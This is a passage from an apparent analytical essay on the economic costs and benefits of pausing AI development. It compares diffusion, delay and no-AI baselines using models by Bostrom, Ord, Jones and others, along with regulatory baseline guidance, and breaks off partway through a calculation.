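Opponents of a pause often describe its economic harm without accounting for the continued spread of today's models. While serving as Donald Trump's adviser on AI, David Sacks attacked efforts to slow the technology for "all the damage that would do to our economic growth", according to Fortune (2026). Some of that damage could come quickly, because a pause could reduce spending on new data centres, which counts towards GDP in the year companies build them. A projection that counts only the productivity gains from existing models would miss this loss, as well as whatever the workers and money diverted from data centres produced instead.

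The post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* considers the longer term and compares pausing AI today with pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but progress in most of the others came to depend on it. The post predicts that the same will be true of AI, and that AI will raise growth rates at least tenfold.

The analogy could describe either giving up electricity in 1880 or freezing the technology then and letting existing equipment spread. Giving it up would have meant losing even the telegraph. Under a freeze, people would have had more telegraphs and electric lamps, but no modern power grid. New York's first central power station opened in 1882, and practical alternating-current motors came later in the decade. A freeze would therefore still have been a great loss, because in 1880 the most useful inventions had yet to come.

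Good motors were available by 1920, but many factories still had to rearrange their machines and buildings to benefit from them. If new electrical inventions had stopped then, existing ones would still have produced a great deal of growth. The comparison is therefore strong if today's AI is like electricity in 1880, but much weaker if it is like electricity in 1920.

A commenter under the post takes a view close to the second of these. The commenter argues that if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving at its 2027 level, growth would still rise comfortably above 5 per cent a year as people adapted AI to robotics and other uses. The commenter thinks current models are already intelligent enough for a fair amount of manual work, and that the remaining problems are ordinary engineering: choosing which robots to mass-produce, training them for particular jobs and perhaps making chips that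 use less energy. The commenter expects robots to replace at least 10 per cent of manual labour by 2030 even if a pause begins by 2027.

A pause might even remove one reason for delay. While general AI is improving quickly, a robot maker may prefer to wait a year or two for a model that learns new jobs more easily.

The post casts doubt on the forecast for robots, with or without a pause, and notes that most pause proposals would limit the supply of AI chips. Robot makers need these chips too, partly because they train robots in computer simulations. Robotics depends more on collecting data than on computing power, so the limits would slow it, though less than they would slow language models. How fast the economy grows as today's models spread therefore depends partly on how governments enforce the pause.

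The commenter offers no calculation for the 5 per cent, and there are reasons to doubt it. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws on the O-ring theory, in which the hardest part to replace limits the speed of a complicated process. Even if AI made all software free, other parts of the economy would still hold back growth.

Suppose manual work accounts for 30 per cent of GDP, and robots take over a tenth of it within four years at no cost. The workers they free could add about 3 per cent to GDP, or 0.75 percentage points a year. Raising growth from 2 to 5 per cent for those four years would require robots to take over about 40 per cent of manual work. Faster office work and investment in robot factories could make up some of the difference, but the forecast use of robots would not be enough alone.

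Most published forecasts are also lower, including some that allow AI to keep improving. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) includes two from 2023 that put AI's contribution at 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points a year. With trend growth of 2 per cent, total growth would be 3.5 and 4.8 per cent a year.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median answer in every group was growth of 2.5 per cent a year, with substantial advances in AI by 2030. The survey also asked about slow and rapid progress, and Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the answers for 2050. The median economist expected growth of 2 per cent with slow progress and 3.5 per cent with rapid progress. AI experts expected 5.3 per cent in the rapid case. The slow scenario still includes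 some progress, so these economists would presumably expect no more than about 2 per cent if AI capability stopped improving.

In these forecasts too, the gain from rapid AI progress depends on what it is compared with. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* calculates that the American economy would be 25 per cent larger in 2050 if it grew at 3.5 per cent a year rather than 2.5 per cent. But 2.5 per cent is the growth people expect when AI keeps advancing. Compared with growth of 2 per cent, rapid progress would make the economy about 40 per cent larger.

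If the commenter is right about existing AI, the alternative to fast AI is far better than these forecasts imply. The commenter also thinks growth above 10 per cent is almost inevitable if development continues. After twenty years, an economy growing at 10 per cent would be 4.5 times as large as one growing at 2 per cent, but only 2.5 times as large as one growing at 5 per cent. Fast AI would still raise incomes a lot, but a planner who chose it would lose a much richer alternative if it went wrong.

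## Comparing with the same frontier reached years later

More capable AI never arrives in a world with no AI or with only today's models. But a pause, unlike a ban, is temporary, so if developers use the extra years to make AI safer and then continue, the alternative to fast development is reaching the same frontier later.

Ord argues in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that if a breakthrough was bound to happen eventually, whoever makes it has only brought the date forward. Comparing it with a world where it never happens can therefore greatly overstate the value of making it sooner. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so its first inventors probably changed only when it started. The phonetic alphabet, by contrast, was invented just once. Advanced AI looks more like farming, because several companies are trying to build it.

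### What a delay costs

Suppose the delayed path reaches every stage D years after the fast path. Let F be the discounted value of the fast path if it goes well, W the discounted value of the D years of waiting, and ρ the discount rate. After the wait the world gets everything the fast path offers, but D years late, so

value of the delayed path = W + e^(−ρD) × F

cost of the delay = (1 − e^(−ρD)) × F − W.

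Suppose a year of life is worth 6 today and would be worth 6.9 in every year with advanced AI. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, F is 345. A ten-year delay removes 62.5 of that, but the ten years of waiting are worth 54.4, so the net loss is about 8. Never building the AI would mean a loss of 45. Leaving out W treats the waiting years as worthless and overstates the loss from the delay nearly eightfold.

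In this example the world loses only ten years of a fixed improvement. If the benefits of AI keep growing, every later year is also worse than it would have been without the delay, so the loss is larger. Ordinary growth during the wait reduces the loss, because the world is richer by the time the AI arrives.

The formula treats humanity as a single stream of well-being, in which new people replace those who die. For people alive today, a delay has a further cost, because some of them will die before it ends. Take Bostrom's figures of 40 remaining years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If one person in 40 dies each year, 22 per cent of today's population will die during a ten-year delay. The average loss per person is

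(1 − e^(−D/40)) × (1,400 − 40) = 0.22 × 1,360, or about 300 years.

A one-year delay reduces life expectancy by an average of about 34 years per person. The whole loss falls on people who die before the AI arrives, most of whom are old or ill. Those who survive lose no years, because they can still expect 1,400 more when it arrives.

### Moving all of progress forward or back

Ord's general model of such shifts uses a curve v(t) that shows how much value humanity produces at each moment, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. An advancement shifts the future part of the curve left by a short time d, so the new curve is v(t + d). A delay shifts it right and leaves a gap at the start, which Ord fills with a flat line at today's level.

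There is no discounting here, and the result depends on what eventually ends the human story. If the end comes on a fixed date, for instance because the Sun burns out, a delay of D years adds D years at today's level and removes D years at the final level. It costs roughly

(final value per year − present value per year) × D.

If the present is worth 100 a year and the last year of the future would be worth 1,000, a one-year delay reduces total value by 900. The loss is the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion.

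If progress causes humanity's end, for example through a dangerous invention, delaying progress delays the end too. Humanity then gets the same future with an extra year at the start, so the one-year delay is a gain of 100. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay that makes the same argument without the mathematics, compares rushing ahead in this case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, which gets the listener to the best songs sooner but means hearing less music.

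The essay objects that arguments for faster progress rarely address which kind of ending is more likely. It takes no position on that question itself, and does not claim that progress is bad. The question is hard to avoid for AI, because the main worry about fast progress is that it could end in extinction.

An AI pause also differs from Ord's delay in two ways. First, his whole curve shifts, whereas a pause holds back AI while medicine, law and AI safety research continue. Forethought calls changes in the relative speed of different fields "differential progress", and the argument about uniform shifts does not settle whether such changes are good. Second, his flat line leaves out ordinary growth during the delay, which is negligible over a few days but adds up to a fair amount over ten years.

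### How long to wait for safer AI

Delaying AI is mostly a loss if the danger stays the same. Bostrom uses timing models to estimate how long it is worth waiting if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime.

In the simplest version, mortality stays constant at m₀ = 1/40 a year until the launch of superintelligence and falls to m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. A failed launch kills everyone. The probability of failure starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed percentage each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate r. A launch after t years then gives the average person an expected

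(1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

further years of life. The first term counts the years people live while waiting. The other multiplies the chance of surviving the wait, the chance that the launch succeeds, and the 1,400 years that follow.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule: launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

Suppose a launch has a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone, and the risk falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it by 5 percentage points. Meanwhile 2.5 per cent of people die of ordinary causes, but half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the net loss from waiting is only about 1.25 points and the wait is worthwhile. At a risk of 20 per cent, the gain and loss from a year's wait are both about 2 points. The exact threshold above which waiting is worthwhile is 18.6 per cent.

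With no safety progress, r is zero and the threshold is 97 per cent, the same as in the choice between now and never. The acceptable risk drops from 97 to 19 per cent because the alternative becomes a safer launch a little later, while the people and the AI stay the same.

These are the optimal waits in years, first with no discounting and then with a discount rate of 3 per cent:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
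|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / never launch | 0 / never launch |
| 1% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 29.1 | 14.3 / 75.8 |
| 10% | 0 / 0 | 0.7 / 2.6 | 9.4 / 11.3 | 13.8 / 15.8 |
| 50% | 0.6 / 0.6 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 3.9 / 3.9 | 4.6 / 4.6 |
| 90% | 0.7 / 0.7 | 1.3 / 1.3 | 1.7 / 1.7 | 1.9 / 1.9 |

A short wait is enough when safety work goes fast, but if the work goes very slowly, waiting achieves little and people die in the meantime. The waits are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but real. Discounting lengthens them because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add.

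In Bostrom's model, if life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the optimal wait falls from the 11.3 years in the table to 6.7 years. If extra years of life also become less valuable the more of them a person has, the wait rises to 8.4 years. Launching at the optimal time in that last case still carries a 21 per cent risk of killing everyone.

The best launch date also varies from person to person. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the formula implies that someone with 10 years left should want to launch after about four months, at a risk of 48 per cent. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13 per cent. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because they tend to have less to lose and less time to wait.

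The model's weakest input is the rate of safety progress, which nobody knows how to measure. With an initial risk of 80 per cent and a 3 per cent discount rate, the optimal wait is under five years if the risk halves every year and about 76 years if it falls by 1 per cent a year. The model also leaves out future generations, but Bostrom notes that when they are counted, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction.

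### A year before AGI and a year after it

A halt in 2026 could have very different effects from an equally long pause just before the launch of superintelligence. Bostrom therefore separates the time until developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. The paper does not sharply distinguish AGI from superintelligence.

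The argument for pausing late is that researchers learn most once they have the real system, because they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Before AGI exists, they have to work on weaker models and guess which methods will carry over. Bostrom assumes that during a pause at that later point, the risk falls by 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent a year for five years and 2 per cent a year after that. On these numbers, the first 1.3 years of the pause cut the risk by almost half. Waiting the same time before AGI, at 5 per cent a year, would cut it by about 6 per cent.

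In one scenario, AGI is five years away. The best pause after AGI lasts about nine months if today's risk is 20 per cent and 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent. When the planner can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the model's best plan in both cases is to get there at once and then pause for 1.3 years. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, launch then comes five years earlier, but at a risk of 26 per cent instead of 20.

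So under the model, a later pause can be worthwhile even if a halt today is not. That conclusion assumes a burst of safety progress after AGI. An early delay would look better if researchers could learn nearly as much from today's AI systems, or if competition left no time for the later pause. Bostrom accepts that the leading developer is now only a few months ahead, and he does not present his models as policy advice.

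The length of the pause doesn't have to be fixed in advance either. In another version, the planner does not know how dangerous the system is and runs tests that a riskier system is more likely to fail. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent. In a different scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years because good results allow an earlier launch. With testing, the delayed path is a range of possible dates, and D is only their average.

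### When waiting costs growth instead of lives

In Bostrom's models, the loss from waiting comes mainly from deaths. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* adds a pause to the first of Jones's models, where the benefit of AI is faster growth. The economy still grows by 2 per cent a year during the pause, so the loss is the difference between ordinary growth and growth with AI.

One set of results concerns a six-month pause on AI that brings 30 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk of extinction for every year it runs. The pause reduces that yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. It is worthwhile only if extra consumption keeps much of its value as people get richer, and even then only with a low discount rate or the larger reduction in risk. At best, the pause raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27 per cent. When it is not worthwhile, it lowers that value by up to about 0.4 per cent.

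Houlden then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, and the yearly risk falls by 10 or 20 per cent for each year of waiting. In many cases in the published table, the recommended pause is zero. In others it is longer, such as 5 years, which lowers the yearly risk to 0.6 per cent, or 13 years, which lowers it to 0.27 per cent.

In August 2025 Houlden added a correction because the code had searched for a local optimum, the best choice among similar ones, instead of the best overall. With the corrected code, a pause is optimal in some further cases. If a short pause makes things slightly worse, a local search stops at zero and can miss a longer pause that would make things better. For the same reason, we can infer little about a ten-year pause from the losses caused by a six-month one.

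### A trillion dollars for a tenth of a point

Opponents of a pause can also estimate the dollar value of lost time directly. Clancy used two short calculations to estimate that one year of 2.1 per cent growth instead of 2 per cent is worth $1.2 trillion.

The income gain is $90 per person each year. The average American is about 40 and might work for another 25 years, so the total gain for 340 million people is $765 billion.

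American life expectancy normally rises by about 0.1 years each year. The growth rate in the example is one-twentieth higher than usual, so Clancy makes the gain in life expectancy one-twentieth larger too. The extra gain is 0.005 years, or 1.8 days, per person. These extra days are worth $479 billion if a year of life is valued at $282,000, the bottom of the range that the American health department uses, and about $2.6 trillion at the top of the range, $1.5 million.

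The calculation ignores discounting, population change and people not yet born, and it keeps the $90 fixed although incomes grow. Clancy's fuller model accounts for these points and also gives $1.2 trillion. Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), which presents the calculator based on this model, explains that the model follows both paths for 300 years. The gain is measured as the cash people would need today to be equally well off without the faster growth.

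One-twentieth of a year's progress is about 18 days, so in Ord's terms, Clancy has estimated the value of advancing American progress by 18 days. Advancing it by a full year would be worth roughly $25 trillion, or about 80 per cent of American GDP.

Séb Krier applied the estimate to AI in a comment that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted. He argues that a pause would sacrifice enormous value over time, keep more people in extreme poverty and cause needless deaths by delaying medical advances. Krier allows that some circumstances might justify a delay, but thinks it would require very strong evidence.

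The cost of a pause depends on how much it slows growth. If a year without new frontier models lowered growth from 2.1 to 2 per cent and the economy never made up the loss, the pause would cost Clancy's $1.2 trillion. If it lowered growth by a full percentage point, the cost would be about ten times as large. Faster progress after the pause would reduce the cost.

A more basic objection is that the estimate counts the cost of delay but not the benefit. Clancy was writing about the value of progress in general, and the short calculation has no term for the chance that faster progress causes a catastrophe. With all American lives again valued at $3,400 trillion, a delay that costs $1.2 trillion pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.035 percentage points, or one chance in about 2,800. A delay that costs ten times as much would need to lower it by 0.35 points.

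These numbers are small but not zero, and Krier could reply that nobody has shown that a pause would reduce risk by even that much. We can use the $1.2 trillion to work out how much a delay would have to reduce risk to be worthwhile, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

### RAND's price for a year

In his work for RAND, Sytsma estimates what it would be worth to bring forward by one year the moment when AI agents can start copying themselves. In the simulations of Agent World, this takeoff happens between 2026 and 2030. The gain, as a multiple of GDP in 2025, depends on the discount rate:

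| Discount rate | Median | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| 8% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 12% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

At 8 per cent, the median gain from accelerating by a year is 60 per cent of GDP, or 5 per cent per month. For the United States, a month would be worth about $1.4 trillion. Sytsma stresses that these figures are for a successful acceleration and exclude any harm that rushing might do to safety.

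Sytsma's method for estimating the gain from an earlier takeoff appears to count more than the effect of AI. It subtracts each year's output in a simulated economy from the next year's, then adds up the discounted differences from the year before takeoff until 2045. This amounts to moving the entire economy forward by a year. But output in 2035 also depends on population size, ordinary research and the price of computer chips, and none of these would be a year ahead just because the agents arrived a year early.

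We can test the method by applying the same formula, at the same 8 per cent discount rate, to an economy with no AI, where output grows by 1.8 per cent a year as in the RAND baseline. There is no takeoff to bring forward, so the formula should give zero, but it gives between 0.15 and 0.22 of GDP, depending on the year in which the sum begins. That is about the 5th percentile in the table and roughly 30 per cent of the median.

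Subtracting this would lower the median from 60 to around 40 per cent of GDP. This correction is rough because ordinary growth and AI interact in the model. A better method would be to run each simulation twice, moving only the takeoff date by a year, and compare the output. The estimate also leaves out gains after 2045, which could be large, so the true figure might still be above 60 per cent.

Sytsma uses the monthly figure to judge how much delay safety measures could justify. The most cautious planner would give up agents altogether for safety benefits worth 1.2 times GDP, which equals the loss from a 24-month delay at 5 per cent a month. With the lower estimate, the same planner could accept a delay of nearly three years.

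### Why a fixed delay becomes a growing gap in income

The effect of a ten-year delay on income depends on how fast the economy is growing. An economy ten years behind another is 18 per cent poorer if both grow at 2 per cent a year, and 81 per cent poorer if both grow at 18 per cent.

Poorer countries may reach the same frontier years later even if nobody pauses AI, because they have reasons to automate later. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker who earns $65,000, but not one who earns $2,000. Poorer countries also pay higher interest when they borrow to buy such machines, and often lack the reliable electricity to run them. If they always adopt AI ten years after the leaders, the income gap grows as long as the leaders' growth accelerates.

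The same arithmetic applies to a delay for the whole world. Suppose growth on the fast path rises steadily from 2 to 18 per cent a year over fifteen years and then stays there. On the delayed path, growth stays at 2 per cent for ten years before the same acceleration begins. The last column uses Jones's curve with a ceiling at 7:

| Year | Income, fast path | Income, delayed path | Fast ÷ delayed | Gap in the value of a year of life |
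|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 126 | 111 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 208 | 122 | 1.7 | 0.34 |
| 15 | 448 | 154 | 2.9 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 1,102 | 254 | 4.3 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 2,711 | 547 | 5.0 | 0.15 |
| 35 | 16,402 | 3,312 | 5.0 | 0.02 |

Although the acceleration is never more than ten years late, income on the delayed path ends up at a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. That ratio stays constant from year 25, when both economies are growing at 18 per cent, but the absolute gap in income keeps widening.

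The gap in well-being, however, is widest around year 15 and has almost closed by year 35, because by then people on both paths are so rich that more money hardly helps them. If well-being rose with the logarithm of income, the gap would never close, because being five times richer would always add the same amount of well-being. People who died during the ten years still lose out if the AI would have kept them alive.

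## The mistake of comparing an AI future with an unchanging present

The world keeps changing on every comparison path described so far. Even if AI models never improved and nobody found new uses for them, incomes would grow at the trend rate, doctors would find new treatments and new dangers would appear. People can easily forget this and compare a future with AI to today's world.

There are two ways to measure the effect of an event. A before-and-after comparison measures the difference between the situation before the event and the situation after it. A with-and-without comparison measures the difference, on a single date, between a world in which the event happened and one in which it did not. The two give the same result only if nothing else would have changed in the meantime.

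The difference between before-and-after and with-and-without comparisons matters in environmental damage claims. The Joint Assessment Team's *Baseline* (2003), a set of slides on how to assess such damage in the United States, defines the baseline as the condition a natural resource would be in today if the pollution had never happened. That can differ from its condition before the pollution. Suppose a river had 1,000 fish before a chemical spill and has 500 afterwards, but other, legal discharges would have reduced the number to 800 anyway. The loss attributed to the spill is 500 fish in a before-and-after comparison but 300 in a with-and-without comparison.

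A before-and-after comparison can also miss a benefit. If factories emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year and would emit 130 in ten years without a new law, a law that caps emissions at 100 prevents 30 tonnes a year by then. Someone who compares emissions before and after the law would see no change and might conclude that it did nothing.

### Twenty years of growth

Suppose income grows by 2.5 per cent a year with AI and would grow by 2 per cent without it. After twenty years,

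income with AI = 1.025^20 = 1.64 times today's

income without AI = 1.02^20 = 1.49 times today's.

People with AI are 64 per cent richer than people are now, but only about 10 per cent richer than they would have been without it (1.64 ÷ 1.49 = 1.10). Roughly three-quarters of the rise would therefore have happened anyway. AI's share is smaller still on Jones's curve with a ceiling, where the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 6.39 with AI and to 6.33 without it. AI accounts for about a sixth of that improvement.

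The size of the mistake depends on how much AI does:

| Growth with AI | Income after 20 years (today = 100) | Compared with today | Compared with 2 per cent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 135 | +35% | −9% |
| 2.5% | 164 | +64% | +10% |
| 5% | 265 | +165% | +79% |
| 10% | 673 | +573% | +353% |

If AI somehow slowed growth to 1.5 per cent a year, a before-and-after comparison would still show a gain of 35 per cent over 20 years, although AI had made people poorer than they would have been. At 10 per cent growth, the comparison with today is still wrong, but it gives the right general impression because ordinary growth accounts for less than a tenth of the rise. Using today as the baseline therefore makes little difference for people who expect AI to transform the economy, but it can seriously mislead those who expect modest gains.

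### What official guidance requires

Governments face the same problem whenever they estimate what a new rule would achieve. In the United States, federal agencies' main instructions for weighing costs and benefits are in Circular A-4. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it in 2003 and replaced it with a longer version in November 2023. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but OMB withdrew it in February 2025 and reinstated the old one. President Trump had ordered the change.

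The return to the 2003 text makes little difference here. Under that text, agencies should give their best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed action, taking into account changes in markets and other outside conditions. They may assume the future will resemble the present only if that is a reasonable forecast. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice would change the result much, they should consider trying more than one. The draft of the 2023 version was more explicit that if a harm is likely to get worse, the baseline should show it getting worse.

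Impact assessments in the European Union follow the same principle. They compare each option with what would happen if policy stayed the same, including how the problem itself would develop. Similarly, Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's assessments, defines a policy's impact as the difference between the costs and benefits with the policy and those without it (RPC, 2020).

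The committee also considers what businesses would have done voluntarily. This could matter a lot for AI. If a law requires developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, and most of them would have run the same tests anyway, only the extra tests and the extra delay should count as effects of the law.

Agencies do not always follow such guidance. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, graded American regulatory analyses from 2008 to 2010 on how well they described the world without the rule, "not just now but in the future". The average score was 2.4 out of 5. Of the 72 rules, four scored zero because the baseline was unclear or missing, and 15 scored one because the agency asserted a baseline without evidence.

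Analysts can also choose a baseline that tilts the result. A supporter of fast AI can assume that medicine will stagnate without it, and an opponent can assume that medicine will cure most diseases anyway. Publishing results for several baselines makes such choices easier to notice. It also shows how much of the disagreement comes from the baseline and how much from different views of AI.

### Progress that would have come anyway

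The simplest version of the mistake is to credit AI with ordinary progress. Jones's first model and RAND's estimate of the value of a year's acceleration both do this in part. This raises the risk cutoff because it understates the value of the alternative.

The mistake is harder to see with health. Bostrom answers the warning that superintelligence would kill everyone by noting that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". In the go/no-go model, people have 40 years left to live. That figure comes from today's life expectancy, which statisticians calculate from today's death rates, so it leaves out any medical progress during those years.

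American life expectancy normally rises by about 0.1 years each year, the figure Clancy uses. If ordinary progress continued at that rate worldwide, a person with 40 years left at today's death rates could expect to live about 44 more years.

This hardly matters if superintelligence would give people 1,400 years, because the cutoff stays at about 97 per cent. It matters more in Bostrom's modest case, where people live for 60 more years with superintelligence. If those 60 years already include ordinary medical progress, the cutoff falls from 33 per cent to 27 per cent (1 − 44 ÷ 60).

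### The dangers of a slower world

Assuming a static present can also make the slower path look too good, because it leaves out what might go wrong on that path. Several writers, including the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Russell, have compared developing AGI to "a game of Russian roulette". Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe from the gun, so the analogy suggests that a world without AGI is safe too. Bostrom rejects it for this reason and prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may die in surgery, but without it faces a small and growing daily risk of death.

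Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers carries a 16.7 per cent chance of death. If one person in 40 dies each year, as in Bostrom's models, the average person faces the same chance of dying from ordinary causes within about seven years and four months. The surgery comparison, however, leaves out human extinction. It also leaves out consent, because a patient can refuse surgery but nobody can refuse a superintelligence that someone else launches.

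Background dangers count in favour of fast AI only if fast AI would reduce them. Suppose a nuclear war, an engineered disease or some other event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity each year. In Jones's model, this adds 0.1 percentage points to the effective discount rate. With γ = 2 and 10 per cent growth from AI, the value of the no-AI path falls from 325 to 309. If AI removed the danger, the risk cutoff would rise from 4.9 to 9.6 per cent. If the danger were the same on both paths, the cutoff would barely rise, to 5.0 per cent.

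Anyone who argues for speed because the world without AI is dangerous also has to show that AI would reduce those dangers. Bostrom expects a superintelligence under human control to help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. He also expects the background risk to grow as other powerful technologies appear, which would make an estimate that holds it constant too low.

### What if death rates change before superintelligence arrives?

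Most of Bostrom's models hold the death rate constant until launch. This leaves out both medical progress and new dangers, so the assumed rate could be too high or too low. Bostrom therefore tests what happens if the death rate changes once developers can build AGI but have not yet deployed it widely.

The rule for the best launch date in his simplest timing model shows why this matters. Suppose the risk of a failed launch starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, with no discounting. Changing only the death rate before launch gives these results:

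| Yearly death rate before launch | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 32% | 4.3 years |
| 1 in 40 (Bostrom's usual assumption) | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 1 in 80 | 10% | 15.3 years |

When fewer people die during the wait, there is more time to make the launch safe. If the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400, launching would never be worthwhile in this simple model, because superintelligence would add no years of life.

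Bostrom's own test uses the fuller model, which includes discounting, a better quality of life after launch and a burst of safety progress once AGI exists. In one version, the death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI becomes available. The best pause gets longer, "but not dramatically so", because most of the safety gains come early in the pause and extending it adds less. The 3 per cent discount rate also limits the pause, and is now a stronger reason to hurry than the few remaining deaths.

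With a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, the pauses become much longer in some cases, especially when the initial risk is high. Even if people stopped dying altogether, Bostrom expects a launch to be worthwhile eventually, as long as superintelligence made life much better, people cared somewhat less about the distant future and safety kept improving. If the death rate instead doubles to 1 in 20, the best pauses become somewhat shorter.

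Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in deaths is more likely than a sudden fall. AI systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons or control swarms of armed drones, and competition over AI could start a war. Medical benefits would come more slowly because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people.

An expected fall in the death rate could affect the decision before the rate fell. Suppose we became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then mean five years at roughly today's risk of death and 45 years at a tenth of it, for a total risk equal to about nine and a half years at today's rate. Bostrom accepts that a launch date 50 years away might make sense in that case.

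One critic objects that Bostrom never asks how likely a life-extension breakthrough is without superintelligence. The paper models the pace of safety research in four stages and eight scenarios, but it mentions such a breakthrough only as a possibility. Its probability in the main results is therefore roughly zero, although Bostrom says it could change the best launch date considerably.

A rough calculation suggests that the objection is a serious one for the choice between now and never. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that ordinary medicine, perhaps with the help of weaker AI, will give everyone now alive the same 1,400 years. The average person on the slower path can then expect

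0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,400 = 176 years,

and the risk cutoff falls from 97 to 87 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance it falls to 78 per cent. Even an unlikely breakthrough matters more than ordinary medical progress, because it would be worth so many years.

The objection is weaker against a pause of a year or two. Few people would expect medicine to defeat ageing in that time, and Bostrom's point about clinical trials applies. But a breakthrough that people thought likely within a few decades would still make a longer wait less harmful, because most people who survived the wait would have many years ahead of them anyway.

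### Judging future AI by today's models

The mistakes so far treat the slower path as unchanging. A comparison can also wrongly assume that future AI systems will do no more than today's, which makes the fast path look less valuable than it is.

Arnon's projection relies on studies of early AI tools. That is reasonable for a future in which AI capabilities stay frozen, but it is a mistake to read the projection as the most that AI development could achieve. Arnon projects a 1.5 per cent gain in GDP by 2035. The lowest of Anthropic's three scenarios has a slightly larger gain by 2030, and the highest has a gain more than twenty times as large.

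The difference can come from the share of tasks that AI can affect, which Korinek and colleagues put at 14 per cent in mid-2026. That share limits how much work today's models can be used for, however many firms adopt them, but better models could raise it. Studies of current users can help measure how quickly people are approaching the limit, but they provide little evidence about when it will rise.

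Today's models can also mislead us about the danger. The fact that a current model cannot plan an attack or escape from a test environment is little evidence that a much more capable successor couldn't. Someone who takes the benefits of fast AI from forecasts of future systems, but its risks from experience with current ones, is comparing two different technologies in a way that favours going fast. Taking the risks from future systems and the benefits from current ones is equally unfair in favour of delay.

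### Counting AI twice

An analyst who wants to avoid assuming an unchanging present might use an official growth projection as the comparison. The forecasters have already allowed for an ageing population and other expected changes, but they may have allowed for AI as well.

Suppose an official projection puts growth at 2.3 per cent a year, of which 0.3 points come from AI, and a separate study finds that fast AI would add 1 point to growth compared with an economy without AI. Growth without AI is 2 per cent, so growth on the fast path is 3 per cent. Adding the study's 1 point to the official projection gives 3.3 per cent, because it counts the 0.3 points from AI twice. Starting from 100, income after twenty years would appear to be 191 instead of 181.

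Published forecasts make it easy to count some of AI's contribution twice. The survey median of 2.5 per cent in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* looks like an ordinary growth forecast but already assumes substantial advances in AI. Adding the larger of Cunningham's two estimates of AI's contribution to that median would give total growth of 5.3 per cent, whereas adding it to trend growth gives 4.8 per cent.

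The same projection can also make AI's contribution look too small. If the analyst correctly puts growth on the fast path at 3 per cent but treats the official 2.3 per cent as growth without AI, AI appears to raise income after twenty years by 15 per cent instead of the true 22 per cent.

To avoid both mistakes, the analyst needs to know how much of the projected growth comes from existing AI models and how much from future ones. If 0.2 of the 0.3 points that AI adds come from the spread of existing models and 0.1 from models that nobody has built yet, growth is 2.0 per cent on the no-AI path and 2.2 per cent on the diffusion path, compared with 2.3 per cent in the official projection.

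## How the acceptable risk changes when only the comparison path changes

Published estimates of acceptable risk differ in many assumptions, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the comparison path. We can isolate its effect by keeping Jones's formula and values and changing only that path. Jones published cutoffs for the comparison with a world without AI, and the cutoffs below for other paths are new calculations.

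### One formula for every path

The calculation keeps γ = 2, a year of life worth six years' consumption and an effective discount rate of 2 per cent, so a future spent entirely at the ceiling is again worth 350. Every actual path is worth 350 minus a shortfall. If consumption grows at rate g₁ for T years and at rate g₂ ever after,

shortfall = (1 − e^(−(0.02 + g₁)T)) ÷ (0.02 + g₁) + e^(−(0.02 + g₁)T) ÷ (0.02 + g₂).

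As before, the fast path (10 per cent growth) is worth 341.7 and the no-AI path (2 per cent growth) is worth 325.

For the diffusion path, suppose that the spread of today's models raises growth to 3 per cent for ten years, after which it returns to 2 per cent:

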